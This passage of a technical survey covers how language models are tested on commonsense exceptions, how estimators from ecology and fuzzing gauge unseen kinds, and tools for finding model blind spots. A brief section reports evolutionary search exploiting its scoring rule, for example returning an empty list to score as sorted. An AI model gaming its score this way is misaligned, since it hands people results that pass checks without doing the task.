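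A memorised story about Sally and her marble would not carry over to Python, so the model seems to have a general way of registering that a record no longer matches the world. It could still make errors on altered stories, because it also has to work out that a person who sees the popcorn has an up-to-date record.

### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple posted in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, started a similar argument about arithmetic. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems. Scores varied from set to set, and varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Average scores were usually lower than on the original problems, though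 for GPT-4o the drop was less than one point. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores as a possible sign that the original problems had leaked into training data.

Chance would produce some of this variation. On a set of 100 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. This is an upper estimate, because all 50 sets use the same templates, and a model that always solves some templates and never solves others will vary less. The original set also has only one question per template, so a drop of two or three points for one model means little. Even a consistent drop could occur because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

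Chance cannot explain Mirzadeh and colleagues' other main result, that accuracy fell when they added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by more than 65 points for the worst model. Both models date from 2024, so these figures do not show how current models perform.

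Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the errors as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Another explanation is that the clause leads readers to think they should subtract. Hu and colleagues note that people expect what they read to be informative and relevant, and a school problem rarely mentions a number for no reason. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the gold label is correct, but a pupil might well get the problem wrong. Testing people on both versions would show how much of the drop is specific to models. A second control, like the SalienceControl versions in CORE-100, could replace the clause with an equally long one that contains no number.

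### Unfamiliar conditions and reworded sentences

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changes the conditions of a task but keeps the method the same. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, it is 100. Other variants number the first element of a Python list 1 instead of 0, or swap the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance under the new conditions but clearly worse than under the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' skills depended partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

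Wu and colleagues included a control, a simple question that checks whether the model has understood the new condition. A model that passes this check but fails the task has probably not just misread the instructions. The altered task can still be harder than the original, however, and someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will also make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that people might do worse under time pressure but argued that people could succeed with enough time. They did not measure this. Their items, like ACCORD's, state the unusual condition, so they do not test whether a model notices an unstated one.

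*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou et al., 2020) tested both people and models on altered Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The edits changed the tense, number, gender or voice, inserted extra phrases, or replaced names and nouns. None of them should change what the pronoun refers to. People's answers were more stable than the models' and more often correct. The models were especially sensitive to synonyms and to changes of number and gender. Because people handled the same edits well, added difficulty doesn't explain the models' errors well. Even in 2020, training on a large set of similar questions made the models much more stable, so the weakness was not a fixed limit.

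### What the scores predict elsewhere

Even if a test's builder finds the cause of a drop in scores and repairs the test, the new scores may not predict how models do on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, August 2026) examined this with 23 open-weight models from six families. It used four common-sense benchmarks, a cleaned or paraphrased revision of each, and eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. Three tests of grammar, mathematics and science served as controls for general ability.

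Three of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande, a large collection of questions in the style of Winograd schemas. WinoWhat's ranking was different but no more useful. WinoGrande's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' ranking on a false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat's. Rewording may therefore remove a shortcut but also remove, or obscure with noise, whatever the original shared with other tasks.

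The benchmarks predicted performance on only some of the eight tasks. The links were clearest for the false-belief task and for TRIP, in which a model judges whether a sequence of physical actions is plausible and must attend to the actions' preconditions. The benchmarks were poor predictors of performance on sarcasm and on the emotions behind a remark. On average, a model's benchmark rank differed from its task rank by six places, compared with about 7.7 places for two unrelated rankings of 23 models. Choosing a model by its benchmark rank would therefore often be little better than picking one at random.

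Even the successful predictions may reflect general ability. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and the control tests, no correlation remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models, the analysis could easily miss a real link. They also predicted the scores of each model family from those of the other five. Adding the common-sense scores to model size and the control tests raised the share of variance explained on TRIP from about 4% to 45%, which suggests the common-sense scores carry some extra information.

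The study is of limited use for predicting the quality of a model's advice. The eight tasks are themselves short tests, one with only 31 items, and the models chose among fixed answers without writing out any reasoning. Models can perform differently when they have to act on what they know. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test in which agents cooperate in a simulated environment, several models answered direct questions about beliefs much better than they completed tasks that depended on those beliefs. Gevers and Daelemans also used ordinary accuracy and a related measure, not scores on matched pairs, so it is still unknown whether selectivity would predict behaviour any better.

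## Estimating how many kinds of exception remain unseen

A test contains only the kinds of exception that its generator produced before the builder stopped it. How often each kind has appeared gives some evidence of how many are still missing, and so of whether it is worth continuing. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that the generator could produce but hasn't yet, whereas if every kind has appeared many times, there are probably few left for it to produce.

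Ecologists face the same problem when they count the insect species in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software to find faults. Each input is treated as an animal, and its species is what it makes the software do, such as the path it takes through the code. For an exception test, each generated item is an animal and each kind of exception is a species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species contain almost all the information about the undiscovered ones. Common species would turn up in nearly any sample, so their counts reveal little about what is missing.

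### The chance that the next item is new

Take an invented example. A builder generates *n* = 1,000 exceptions to the rule that a car wash cleans cars and sorts them into 140 kinds. Of these kinds, *f*₁ = 60 appear once and *f*₂ = 25 appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item belongs to a new kind is

*f*₁ / *n* = 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this estimate during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. They wanted to know how often a message would use a three-letter group they had not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of their problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

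The formula works because any of the builder's 1,000 items can be treated as the next to arrive. An item is new to the other 999 only if no other item belongs to its kind, which is true of exactly 60 items. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, use this idea to bound the error. With 1,000 independent draws, their bound on the typical error is about seven percentage points whatever the distribution, and an older result by Robbins lowers this to about three. For the example's counts, the approximation √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n* gives a standard error of one percentage point, so the chance that the next item is of a new kind is probably between 4% and 8%.

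### A minimum for the number of kinds

A 6% chance of something new does not mean that 6% of the kinds are missing. For the number of kinds, the Chao estimate gives a minimum:

*S*_seen + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 140 + 60² / (2 × 25) = 140 + 72 = 212.

If all the rare kinds are equally likely and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of kinds that appear zero, one and two times are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen kinds is therefore *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds that appear once and twice. In the example, λ is 2 × 25 / 60, or 0.83, so a typical rare kind appears about once in 1,200 items. If some kinds are much rarer than that, they add to the unseen total but hardly affect *f*₁ or *f*₂, so the true total is higher than the formula gives.

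Since the total is a minimum, any completeness figure based on it is a maximum, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) points out in applying the formula to music. The builder has found 140 of at least 212 kinds, or at most 66%. The unseen kinds make up only 6% of the generator's output because each is so rare. Dividing the 140 kinds by the 94% of output they cover gives a total of 149, but this is right only if the unseen kinds are as common as the seen ones, and they rarely are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents this second formula for counting the distinct meanings in a model's answers, then proposes a different one.

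The Chao figure is a minimum only on average, and it is sensitive to small counts. The estimate of unseen kinds would rise to 90 if 20 kinds had been seen twice instead of 25, and fall to 60 if 30 had been.

Both estimates are unreliable when the sample is very small. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times and produced six different answers, three of them once and two of them twice. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%, and one more or one fewer answer that appeared only once would move it by nearly seven points. They assumed that the true chance of a new answer was 21%, spread over 21 unseen answers, so the Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly right. The Chao formula gives a minimum of 2.25 unseen answers, which is correct but too low to be useful. They propose a correction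 that moves the Good-Turing estimate towards 50% when single appearances dominate. Here it only changes 20.0% to 20.4%, so a builder would gain more by drawing another hundred items.

### When to stop

A builder deciding whether to continue needs to know how many new kinds further work would yield. Böhme takes a formula for this from ecology. With *f*₀ as the estimated number of unseen kinds, the number that will appear in *m* more items is about

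*f*₀ [1 − (1 − *f*₁ / (*n* *f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*].

For the car-wash example, with *f*₀ = 72, this gives six new kinds in the next 100 items and 41 in the next 1,000. The second thousand would add 18 more, and the third would add eight. These last two figures are probably too low, because 72 is a minimum for the number of unseen kinds.

Predictions also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the original sample. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given time. The second is easier to estimate, and standard methods do so well when the further sample is no larger than the original. For an original sample of size *n*, no method works beyond roughly log *n* times that size (about seven times for *n* = 1,000) without extra assumptions about how rare the rare kinds are.

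A simple stopping rule limits the effort spent on finding each new kind. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping a fuzzer when it reaches fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. If the next item has a 6% chance of showing a new kind, the car-wash builder has to read about 17 items on average to find one, which is little work. At 1% it would take 100 items, and the time might be better spent on a different generator. Such a rule shows when more searching is no longer worth the effort, but dozens of very rare kinds may remain unseen.

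Builders should not judge what remains unseen by how long ago the last new kind of exception appeared. In one of Böhme's fuzzing runs, estimates based on the time since the last discovery swung by up to four orders of magnitude, often within seconds, while the Good-Turing estimate changed smoothly.

### Comparing two sources

Capture-recapture needs no count of repetitions, only two lists. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose the builder's generator has found 140 kinds of exception and a second, independent source, such as a group of car-wash employees, finds 90, of which 45 are also on the first list. The first list contains half of what the second source found. If it also contains half of everything, the total is

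140 × 90 / 45 = 280.

The two lists together contain 185 kinds, so 95 would be missing from both.

This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a kind more likely to be on the other. In practice, some exceptions are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose there are 400 kinds, 100 obvious and 300 obscure, and each source independently finds 80 of the obvious ones and 30 of the obscure ones. Both lists then have 110 kinds, and they share about 64 obvious kinds and three obscure ones. The formula gives 110 × 110 / 67, or about 181, which is less than half the true number. The estimate also completely omits kinds that neither source could ever think of, because they have no effect on either list.

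Two language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same exceptions, so a large overlap between their lists is weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete. A model and a group of tradespeople make a better pair. If one source concentrates on machinery and the other on opening hours, their lists will overlap very little and the formula will instead give too high a total.

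### How well the estimates have done in fuzzing

Böhme's own example, a week-long run on the image-reading library libjpeg-turbo, shows how far the Chao estimate can miss. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The Chao formula gives a total of about 6,370, so the run seemed to be 78% complete. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found about 150 more paths, the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200, and the run seemed to be 98% complete. Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there. But by the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. The 12-hour estimate was almost a thousand too high, judging by the final estimate of 5,408.

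*Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, reports a larger test with less encouraging results. Reachable coverage is the amount of code a fuzzer could ever reach, which corresponds to the number of kinds in a generator's support. The team tried seven estimators, including the Chao estimate. On five small programs whose reachable code they could establish, six of the seven came within 15% of the true value on average after an initial period. They then ran a fuzzer on six widely used programs for a week, 30 times each. The table gives average numbers of basic blocks, which are short stretches of code that always run as a unit.

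| Program | Found in one day | Chao estimate of the maximum after one day | Found in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, the fuzzer later passed the estimated maximum. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the places on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit. For gif2png and jsoncpp, the estimate after a day was that nothing remained to be found. Their best estimator on the small programs, the first-order jackknife, adds *f*₁ to the number found (200 kinds in the car-wash example). Its estimates were too low for all six programs here.

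They conclude that all the estimators underestimate, but their results include some large overestimates. After 15 minutes on jasper, the Chao estimate was 11,213 blocks, more than twice the number the fuzzer found in a week. A builder who treats an early Chao estimate as a guaranteed minimum could therefore be badly wrong.

The way these fuzzers search may explain some of the error in the estimates. They keep any input that reaches new code and make further variants of it, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. It cannot explain all of the error, because early estimates were still far off when Liyanage and colleagues removed the adaptation by treating the results of the week-long runs as complete and drawing random samples from them. The estimates came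 within 3% only once the sample had reached about a tenth of the size needed to find everything.

A run may have gone far enough once *f*₁ has fallen to the level of *f*₂. If all kinds are equally likely, the number of unseen kinds is no greater than *f*₁ from that point on. The car-wash builder, with *f*₁ at 60 and *f*₂ at 25, is well short of that point. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this stopping rule on real programs and on artificial ones whose reachable code is known.

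### How many theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the same reasoning to language models. Their subtitle asks how many theorems the models know, and their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask a model for 20 theorems, and repeat the request 30,000 times.
2. Discard any that do not appear in Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites.
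3. Merge different names for the same theorem.
4. Count how many theorems appear once, twice and so on.
5. Estimate how many more would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

For the last step, the basic formula predicts that a further sample *t* times the size of the first will contain *t f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − … new theorems. When *t* is large, these terms become enormous and their sum is unstable. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and ignores theorems that appear more than six to ten times.

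| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

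Seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total of theorems, which is above the range in the paper's summary, where models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge. The lower shares come mainly from other tasks, such as retrieving medical documents.

Li, Xin and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate for hidden samples up to three times the size of the visible one. The totals in the table extrapolate by a factor of 100, far beyond both the range they checked and the limit Eriksson describes, which is a factor of about 13 for a sample of 600,000 answers. They emphasise that GPT-4o overtakes GPT-3.5 once unseen theorems are counted, but this change in ranking depends on the long extrapolation.

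The totals are also implausible as measures of knowledge, since the estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for Llama 3 3B, a far smaller model. Claude probably gave nearly the same list every time. Similarly, DeepSeek V3 produced only seven different answers when asked 1,000 times to invent a dream job. The estimates describe what a model tends to produce in response to one prompt, and they rose when the prompt gave clearer instructions or requested more theorems at a time. A low estimate of unseen exceptions may likewise mean only that the builder should change the prompt.

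### What can distort the counts

The builder has to define the kinds before counting them, because the definition largely determines the result. If the kinds are the five families of precondition in the grid used earlier, every family will soon appear many times and nothing will seem missing. If every new wording counts as a kind, almost every kind will appear once and the chance of something new will be close to 100%. A useful definition groups items that break the same precondition in the same way, such as all the items about closing time.

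Sorting errors distort these estimates most when they affect rare kinds. If 20 of the 60 kinds seen once are rewordings of common ones, the chance of a new kind falls from 6% to 4%, and the minimum number of unseen kinds falls from 72 to 32. A second person should therefore check every kind that appears only once or twice. The builder also has to count repeats before deleting duplicates, since every kind looks rare in a list without duplicates.

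The formulas assume that each item is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Asking a model for a list of twenty exceptions breaks this assumption, because models tend not to repeat items within a list. Eriksson compares this to packs of trading cards, where it is more reasonable to treat the packs as independent than the cards inside them. The builder can likewise treat each list as one draw.

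*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a formula for draws that contain several kinds: divide the number of draws that contain at least one kind seen nowhere else by the total number of draws. In the paper's example, the hundredth run of a program enters a new region and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The older calculation divides the number of pieces seen once by the number of runs, which gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Only three of the runs contain such a piece, so the new formula gives 3%. In the paper's tests on real software, the older calculation would have led testers to waste seven times as much time before stopping. Applied to lists of exceptions, the new formula estimates the chance that the next list will contain any new kind.

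A generator that learns from its earlier output changes the distribution it samples from. AdaTest does this when it puts past failures into its next prompt. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show that the Good-Turing estimate then describes only repetition within the current batch. The items in a batch can differ from one another and still repeat kinds the builder has already accepted. They also find that false acceptances matter more as the easy discoveries run out, because valid new items become rare while the checker may keep making mistakes at the same rate. To correct for this, the builder can stop adapting, draw a fresh batch with fixed settings, and count the valid items whose kind is missing from the accumulated list. If six of the 200 items in a batch meet that test, the chance that another draw gives a new kind is about 3%.

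Even a perfect estimate covers only the kinds of exception the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a case about power cuts, counting its output will not show that they are missing. Böhme makes the same point about fieldwork, where a net cannot catch insects smaller than its mesh. The frequencies also come from the generator, so an exception that appears once in 1,200 items may be one that car-wash customers run into every week.

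## Whether generators reach exceptions their designers did not foresee

Nobody will know to look for an exception that a generator cannot produce and its designers did not foresee. Some generators do produce exceptions their designers had not thought of, but the extent to which they do so depends on what counts as new.

### Four degrees of novelty

The examples in the table are exceptions to the rule that a car wash cleans the cars people bring to it.

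| Degree of novelty | Example | Generators that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A new filler in a known slot | The car wash closed at seven instead of six | Any, including templates |
| A new combination of known facts | The roof box is too tall for the machine, and the hand-wash bay has closed | Programs that store facts separately |
| A new consequence computed by a simulator | A ladder on the roof jams the brushes | Physics engines and other simulators |
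| A new kind of precondition | A drought order forbids washing cars | Language models and people |

A physics engine can simulate the ladder jamming the brushes without a specific rule about ladders, because its designers coded shapes and motion in general, but it cannot produce the drought order because its simulation does not represent the law.

A closed grammar, meaning a generator with fixed slots, fillers and combining rules, can produce endless items, but only of a fixed set of kinds. If the program with sixteen situations described earlier could use any distance, it would never run out of items, but it would still have only three preconditions to break and 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations in which at least one fails. It has no variable for opening hours, so it can't generate exceptions that depend on closing time until a designer thinks of them and adds that variable.

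A closed grammar can still generate an exception its designers did not foresee, because the words that fill its slots have meanings its variables don't record. ToMi generated one such exception, the apple in the pantry, which researchers discovered only when they asked people. A generator may therefore be unable to detect an exception it has produced.

### Exceptions that somebody once wrote down

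An exception can be new to a test's designers but familiar to many other people. Car-wash staff, for example, know about roof boxes and frozen pipes. If some of them have written about these problems online, a language model can generate these exceptions for a designer who has never thought of them.

In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) measured how much of other people's knowledge a model can supply. Their tool, Weaver, starts from a term such as "pedestrian" and asks a version of GPT-3 about it using 25 relations from ConceptNet, such as types, causes and locations. It then asks the same questions about the answers. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting concepts with lists drawn from documents and from people who had not used Weaver.

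| Task | Concepts on the comparison list | Share that Weaver also produced | Sampled Weaver links judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful memes | 101 | 93.1% | 88% |
| Detecting pedestrians | 146 | 91.8% | 74% |
| Detecting opinions on feminism | 145 | 86.9% | 84% |
| Detecting opinions on climate change | 185 | 91.4% | 76% |

The concepts Weaver missed were of two types. Some were very specific, such as old photos, where Weaver had only "photo". Others combined two concepts it had listed separately, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. Neither type suggests that the model lacked whole areas of knowledge.

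The coverage figures probably overstate how well a model would do with exceptions. For the two opinion tasks, the comparison concepts came from 20 graduate students who worked without Weaver but saw test cases suggested by a language model, so the lists were not fully independent. Concepts are also only topics. A list that includes "umbrella" covers that concept even if it omits the idea a test needs, that an umbrella can hide a pedestrian from a detector.

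The students identified 57.6% more concepts when they used Weaver. Without it, they kept returning to groups of concepts they had already covered. But they found about 11 failing test cases per session either way. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver's users to find more of them in longer sessions, which is plausible but untested.

A model is less useful for finding exceptions that are very recent, or that are rarely written down by the people who know about them. It may also have learned an exception but almost never generate it, as the experiment with theorem names suggested.

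### Surprises from simulators

Designers can know every line of a program and still fail to foresee what it will do. Theoretical computer science has shown that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such surprises from researchers who use evolutionary search, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score best.

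In one story, researchers used evolutionary search to repair a faulty sorting program, scoring each candidate on whether the numbers in its output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The researchers had relied on the rule that if nothing in the output is out of order, the program has sorted its input. They left unstated the precondition that the output still contains the numbers, and the search found a case that broke it. Another search designed an excellent optical system with one lens more than 20 meters thick, because nobody had specified that the lenses should be a practical size.

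These cases are good evidence that a fixed program can expose a precondition its designers never stated. However, the program did not supply the gold label for the exception. The scoring rule gave the empty list full marks, and people had to recognise that something was wrong.

Many of the other surprises came from the software, not from the world. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model, and the search found another impossible arrangement. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, an enormous braking force overflowed the number format and counted as zero, so the simulation scored it as perfectly gentle. A commonsense test that took its labels from these simulators would contain false exceptions.

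Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Evolutionary search also pushes towards extreme cases, so a generator that samples ordinary scenes at random will probably find fewer surprises. A builder who wants surprises should have the simulator search for scenes in which the everyday rule fails, and then have people remove those that could not happen.

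### Labels that require the answer

Gardner and colleagues doubt that programs can make the edits that matter most, those that change a question's answer. Programs can paraphrase a question without changing its answer, but changing the answer is much harder and, they argue, in most cases "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". For example, if a generator's model predicts that people can walk to the car wash to get their car washed, the generator will give that question the wrong label.

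A generator can start from an exception and work backwards to a question, so it does not have to solve the finished question, as the argument assumes it must. If a builder asks a model what could stop a car wash from cleaning a car, and the model lists frozen pipes, the builder knows the answer before writing the question. The model doesn't have to come up with the pipes while working on something else, which is the hard part for whoever takes the test. In Jo's experiment, a model that never recommended driving usually corrected its answer when asked how the car would get clean, which suggests that a direct question does make the exception easier to find. People can also supply the labels, as they did for CORE-100.

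The objection still holds for exceptions that neither the model nor the raters recognise. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts' intuition to reveal every gap in a dataset, so replacing the model with a person reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

### Blind spots in common

A language model used to generate exceptions may miss the same kinds that the model under test fails on. Suppose there are 100 kinds of exception, the generator never produces 30 of them, and the tested model fails on 30. If the two sets of 30 are unrelated, the test covers 70 kinds and the tested model fails on about 21 of them. If the sets are identical, the tested model gets a perfect score, and the builder has no sign that anything is missing.

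One response is to search where two models disagree. In Khani and Ribeiro (2023), *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, this is the basis of a tool called CoDev, which works as follows:

1. A user chooses a concept, meaning a narrow area with its own correct behaviour, and labels a few examples.
2. CoDev trains a small local model on those examples.
3. GPT-3 writes further examples, with a preference for those on which the local model disagrees with the main model.
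4. The user labels them, and each label corrects whichever model was wrong.

When both models make the same error, comparing their answers does not reveal it. Khani and Ribeiro call this false agreement. CoDev therefore also shows the user some examples on which the models agree. When several users have each trained a local model for their own concept, those models are a further check, because they are unlikely to all rely on the same shortcut.

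Khani and Ribeiro tried CoDev on a model for detecting duplicate questions that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already debugged with AdaTest. The earlier debugging covered six concepts and stopped when failures became hard to find. CoDev quickly found about five more sub-categories of bug for each concept. For instance, the model treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates. Both tools used GPT-3 to propose tests, so the new bugs came from steering it differently. A builder who stops finding failures with one search method should therefore try another before concluding that few exceptions remain.

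These sub-categories all fell within concepts that people had supplied, so they don't show that CoDev can reach a new kind of precondition. In a similar experiment, Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev with ten product reviews in which everything about battery life was positive and everything about skin was negative. After five rounds of ten labels each, its accuracy on unbiased reviews was 94.5%, compared with 80.7% after training on the same number of random reviews from the biased set. GPT-3 had begun to write reviews that broke the pattern, but these were new combinations of known facts.

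In a pilot with four users, the examples became increasingly borderline until the users could no longer decide which answer was right. A better generator would not have helped at that point, because nobody could label the examples.

### Filters that discard the unfamiliar

Even if a generator produces an exception outside its designers' scheme, a filter may remove it. The exemplar generator discarded sentences that did not fit its templates, and the agreement rule for CORE-100 excluded a real passport requirement that the raters had not heard of.

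Such filters can remove most of the unforeseen proposals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 valid proposals belong to unforeseen kinds, and a filter keeps 90% of the familiar proposals but only 10% of the unforeseen ones. It passes 855 familiar proposals and five unforeseen ones, so the unforeseen share falls from 5% to 0.6%. Of the 140 valid proposals it rejects, 45, or about a third, are unforeseen.

The builder can therefore recover much of what the filter removes by reading a sample of the rejected proposals. Some of these will be invalid, and it may take someone from the relevant trade to tell them from valid exceptions. Including an "other" category in the sorting scheme also helps, so that an exception is not rejected just because it fits no family.

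### How narrowly people search

People also think of a narrow range of exceptions, which makes the limits of generators look less serious. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used six types to classify the SNLI edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. Three types (swapping single words, inserting words and replacing short phrases) made up 84% of the edits, and only 3% of the edits changed a negation.

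They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each containing either only unedited examples or originals paired with one type of edit. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on three types of edited item.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

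Training on one type of edit improved the model's performance on that type, but made it worse on the other types than a model trained on unedited examples. Joshi and He explain this with a simple linear model in which several features determine the answer. If the edits change only some of those features, the rest look irrelevant and the model learns to ignore them. Under their assumptions, training on such edits does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal.

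Joshi and He found that, with the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose as the examples included more types of edit. Adding more edits in the same mixture helped only up to about 2,000 examples, after which the same number of unedited examples worked better. They infer that the extra edits brought in few new kinds, although they did not count the kinds directly. Their types describe changes in wording, not in preconditions, but the same problem could affect models trained on generated exceptions. Anyone who trains such a model should test it on kinds of exception left out of its training, because success on familiar kinds may hide lower accuracy on others.

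A generator can cover a wider range of cases by drawing on text that neither its designers nor its editors wrote. *CORE* (2022), a generator unrelated to CORE-100, retrieves naturally occurring text to guide each edit. It produced types of edit that earlier generators had not, without anyone specifying them. A builder could retrieve complaints about failed errands in the same way.

### Paying people to find unknown errors

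Checking random cases is a poor way to find rare errors. If 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier misses 5% of those, a reader has to check about 20,000 pages to find one miss. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead paid crowd workers to look for pages that the classifier got wrong. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, with larger payments for errors the classifier had made confidently.

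The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted to the hate-speech task, compared with 9% of pages sampled evenly across its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These comparisons probably overstate the workers' skill at finding errors, because they could see the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page. The severity of the errors is more informative. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence. The errors also formed regular patterns that a new model could partly learn, so the workers had found whole areas that the classifier missed, not just isolated errors.

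An early payment rule rewarded every error equally, so workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had marked as offensive, which were easier to find. Someone who pays for exceptions should pay for new kinds, or most submissions will repeat the easiest kind.

Workers may do better if they know what the model relies on. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program summarises the model's confident decisions as readable rules, which people then try to contradict. For the car-wash question, such a rule might be "walk if the trip is short". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) automates the search. Its program divides the space of cases into regions and samples more from those where errors turn up. This saves labelling effort, but it can only find errors in cases the space already contains.

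The car-wash question came from a casual user, Kévin, who posted it in February 2026, before BrainBench had a category for implicit physical constraints and before Li and colleagues described the presence family. He found a weakness that benchmark builders had not yet named. But this is one famous case, and nobody keeps a record of exceptions that a generator produced first.

The question's novelty is also debatable. Planning programs have long required a truck and a package to be in the same place before loading. Kévin's question applied a similar requirement to an everyday errand and added a misleadingly short distance. By the four degrees above, it is closer to a new combination than to a new kind of precondition, so a generator with variables for location, errand and distance could have produced it.

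### What NOVA proves

Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a loop in which a generator proposes results, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the accepted results influence what the generator proposes next. They prove that the loop eventually finds every valid result and accepts no invalid ones if there are finitely many valid results, the initial list contains no errors, and four conditions hold.

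| Condition | How well it fits an exception test |
|---|---|
| The loop never loses a valid result it has accepted | Easy to meet by keeping a list |
| Every undiscovered result keeps getting enough chances to appear | Fails for kinds outside a closed grammar, uncertain for a language model |
| The checker accepts every valid result with at least some minimum probability | Fails if a filter rules out a kind altogether |
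| The checker never accepts an invalid result | Unrealistic for everyday questions |

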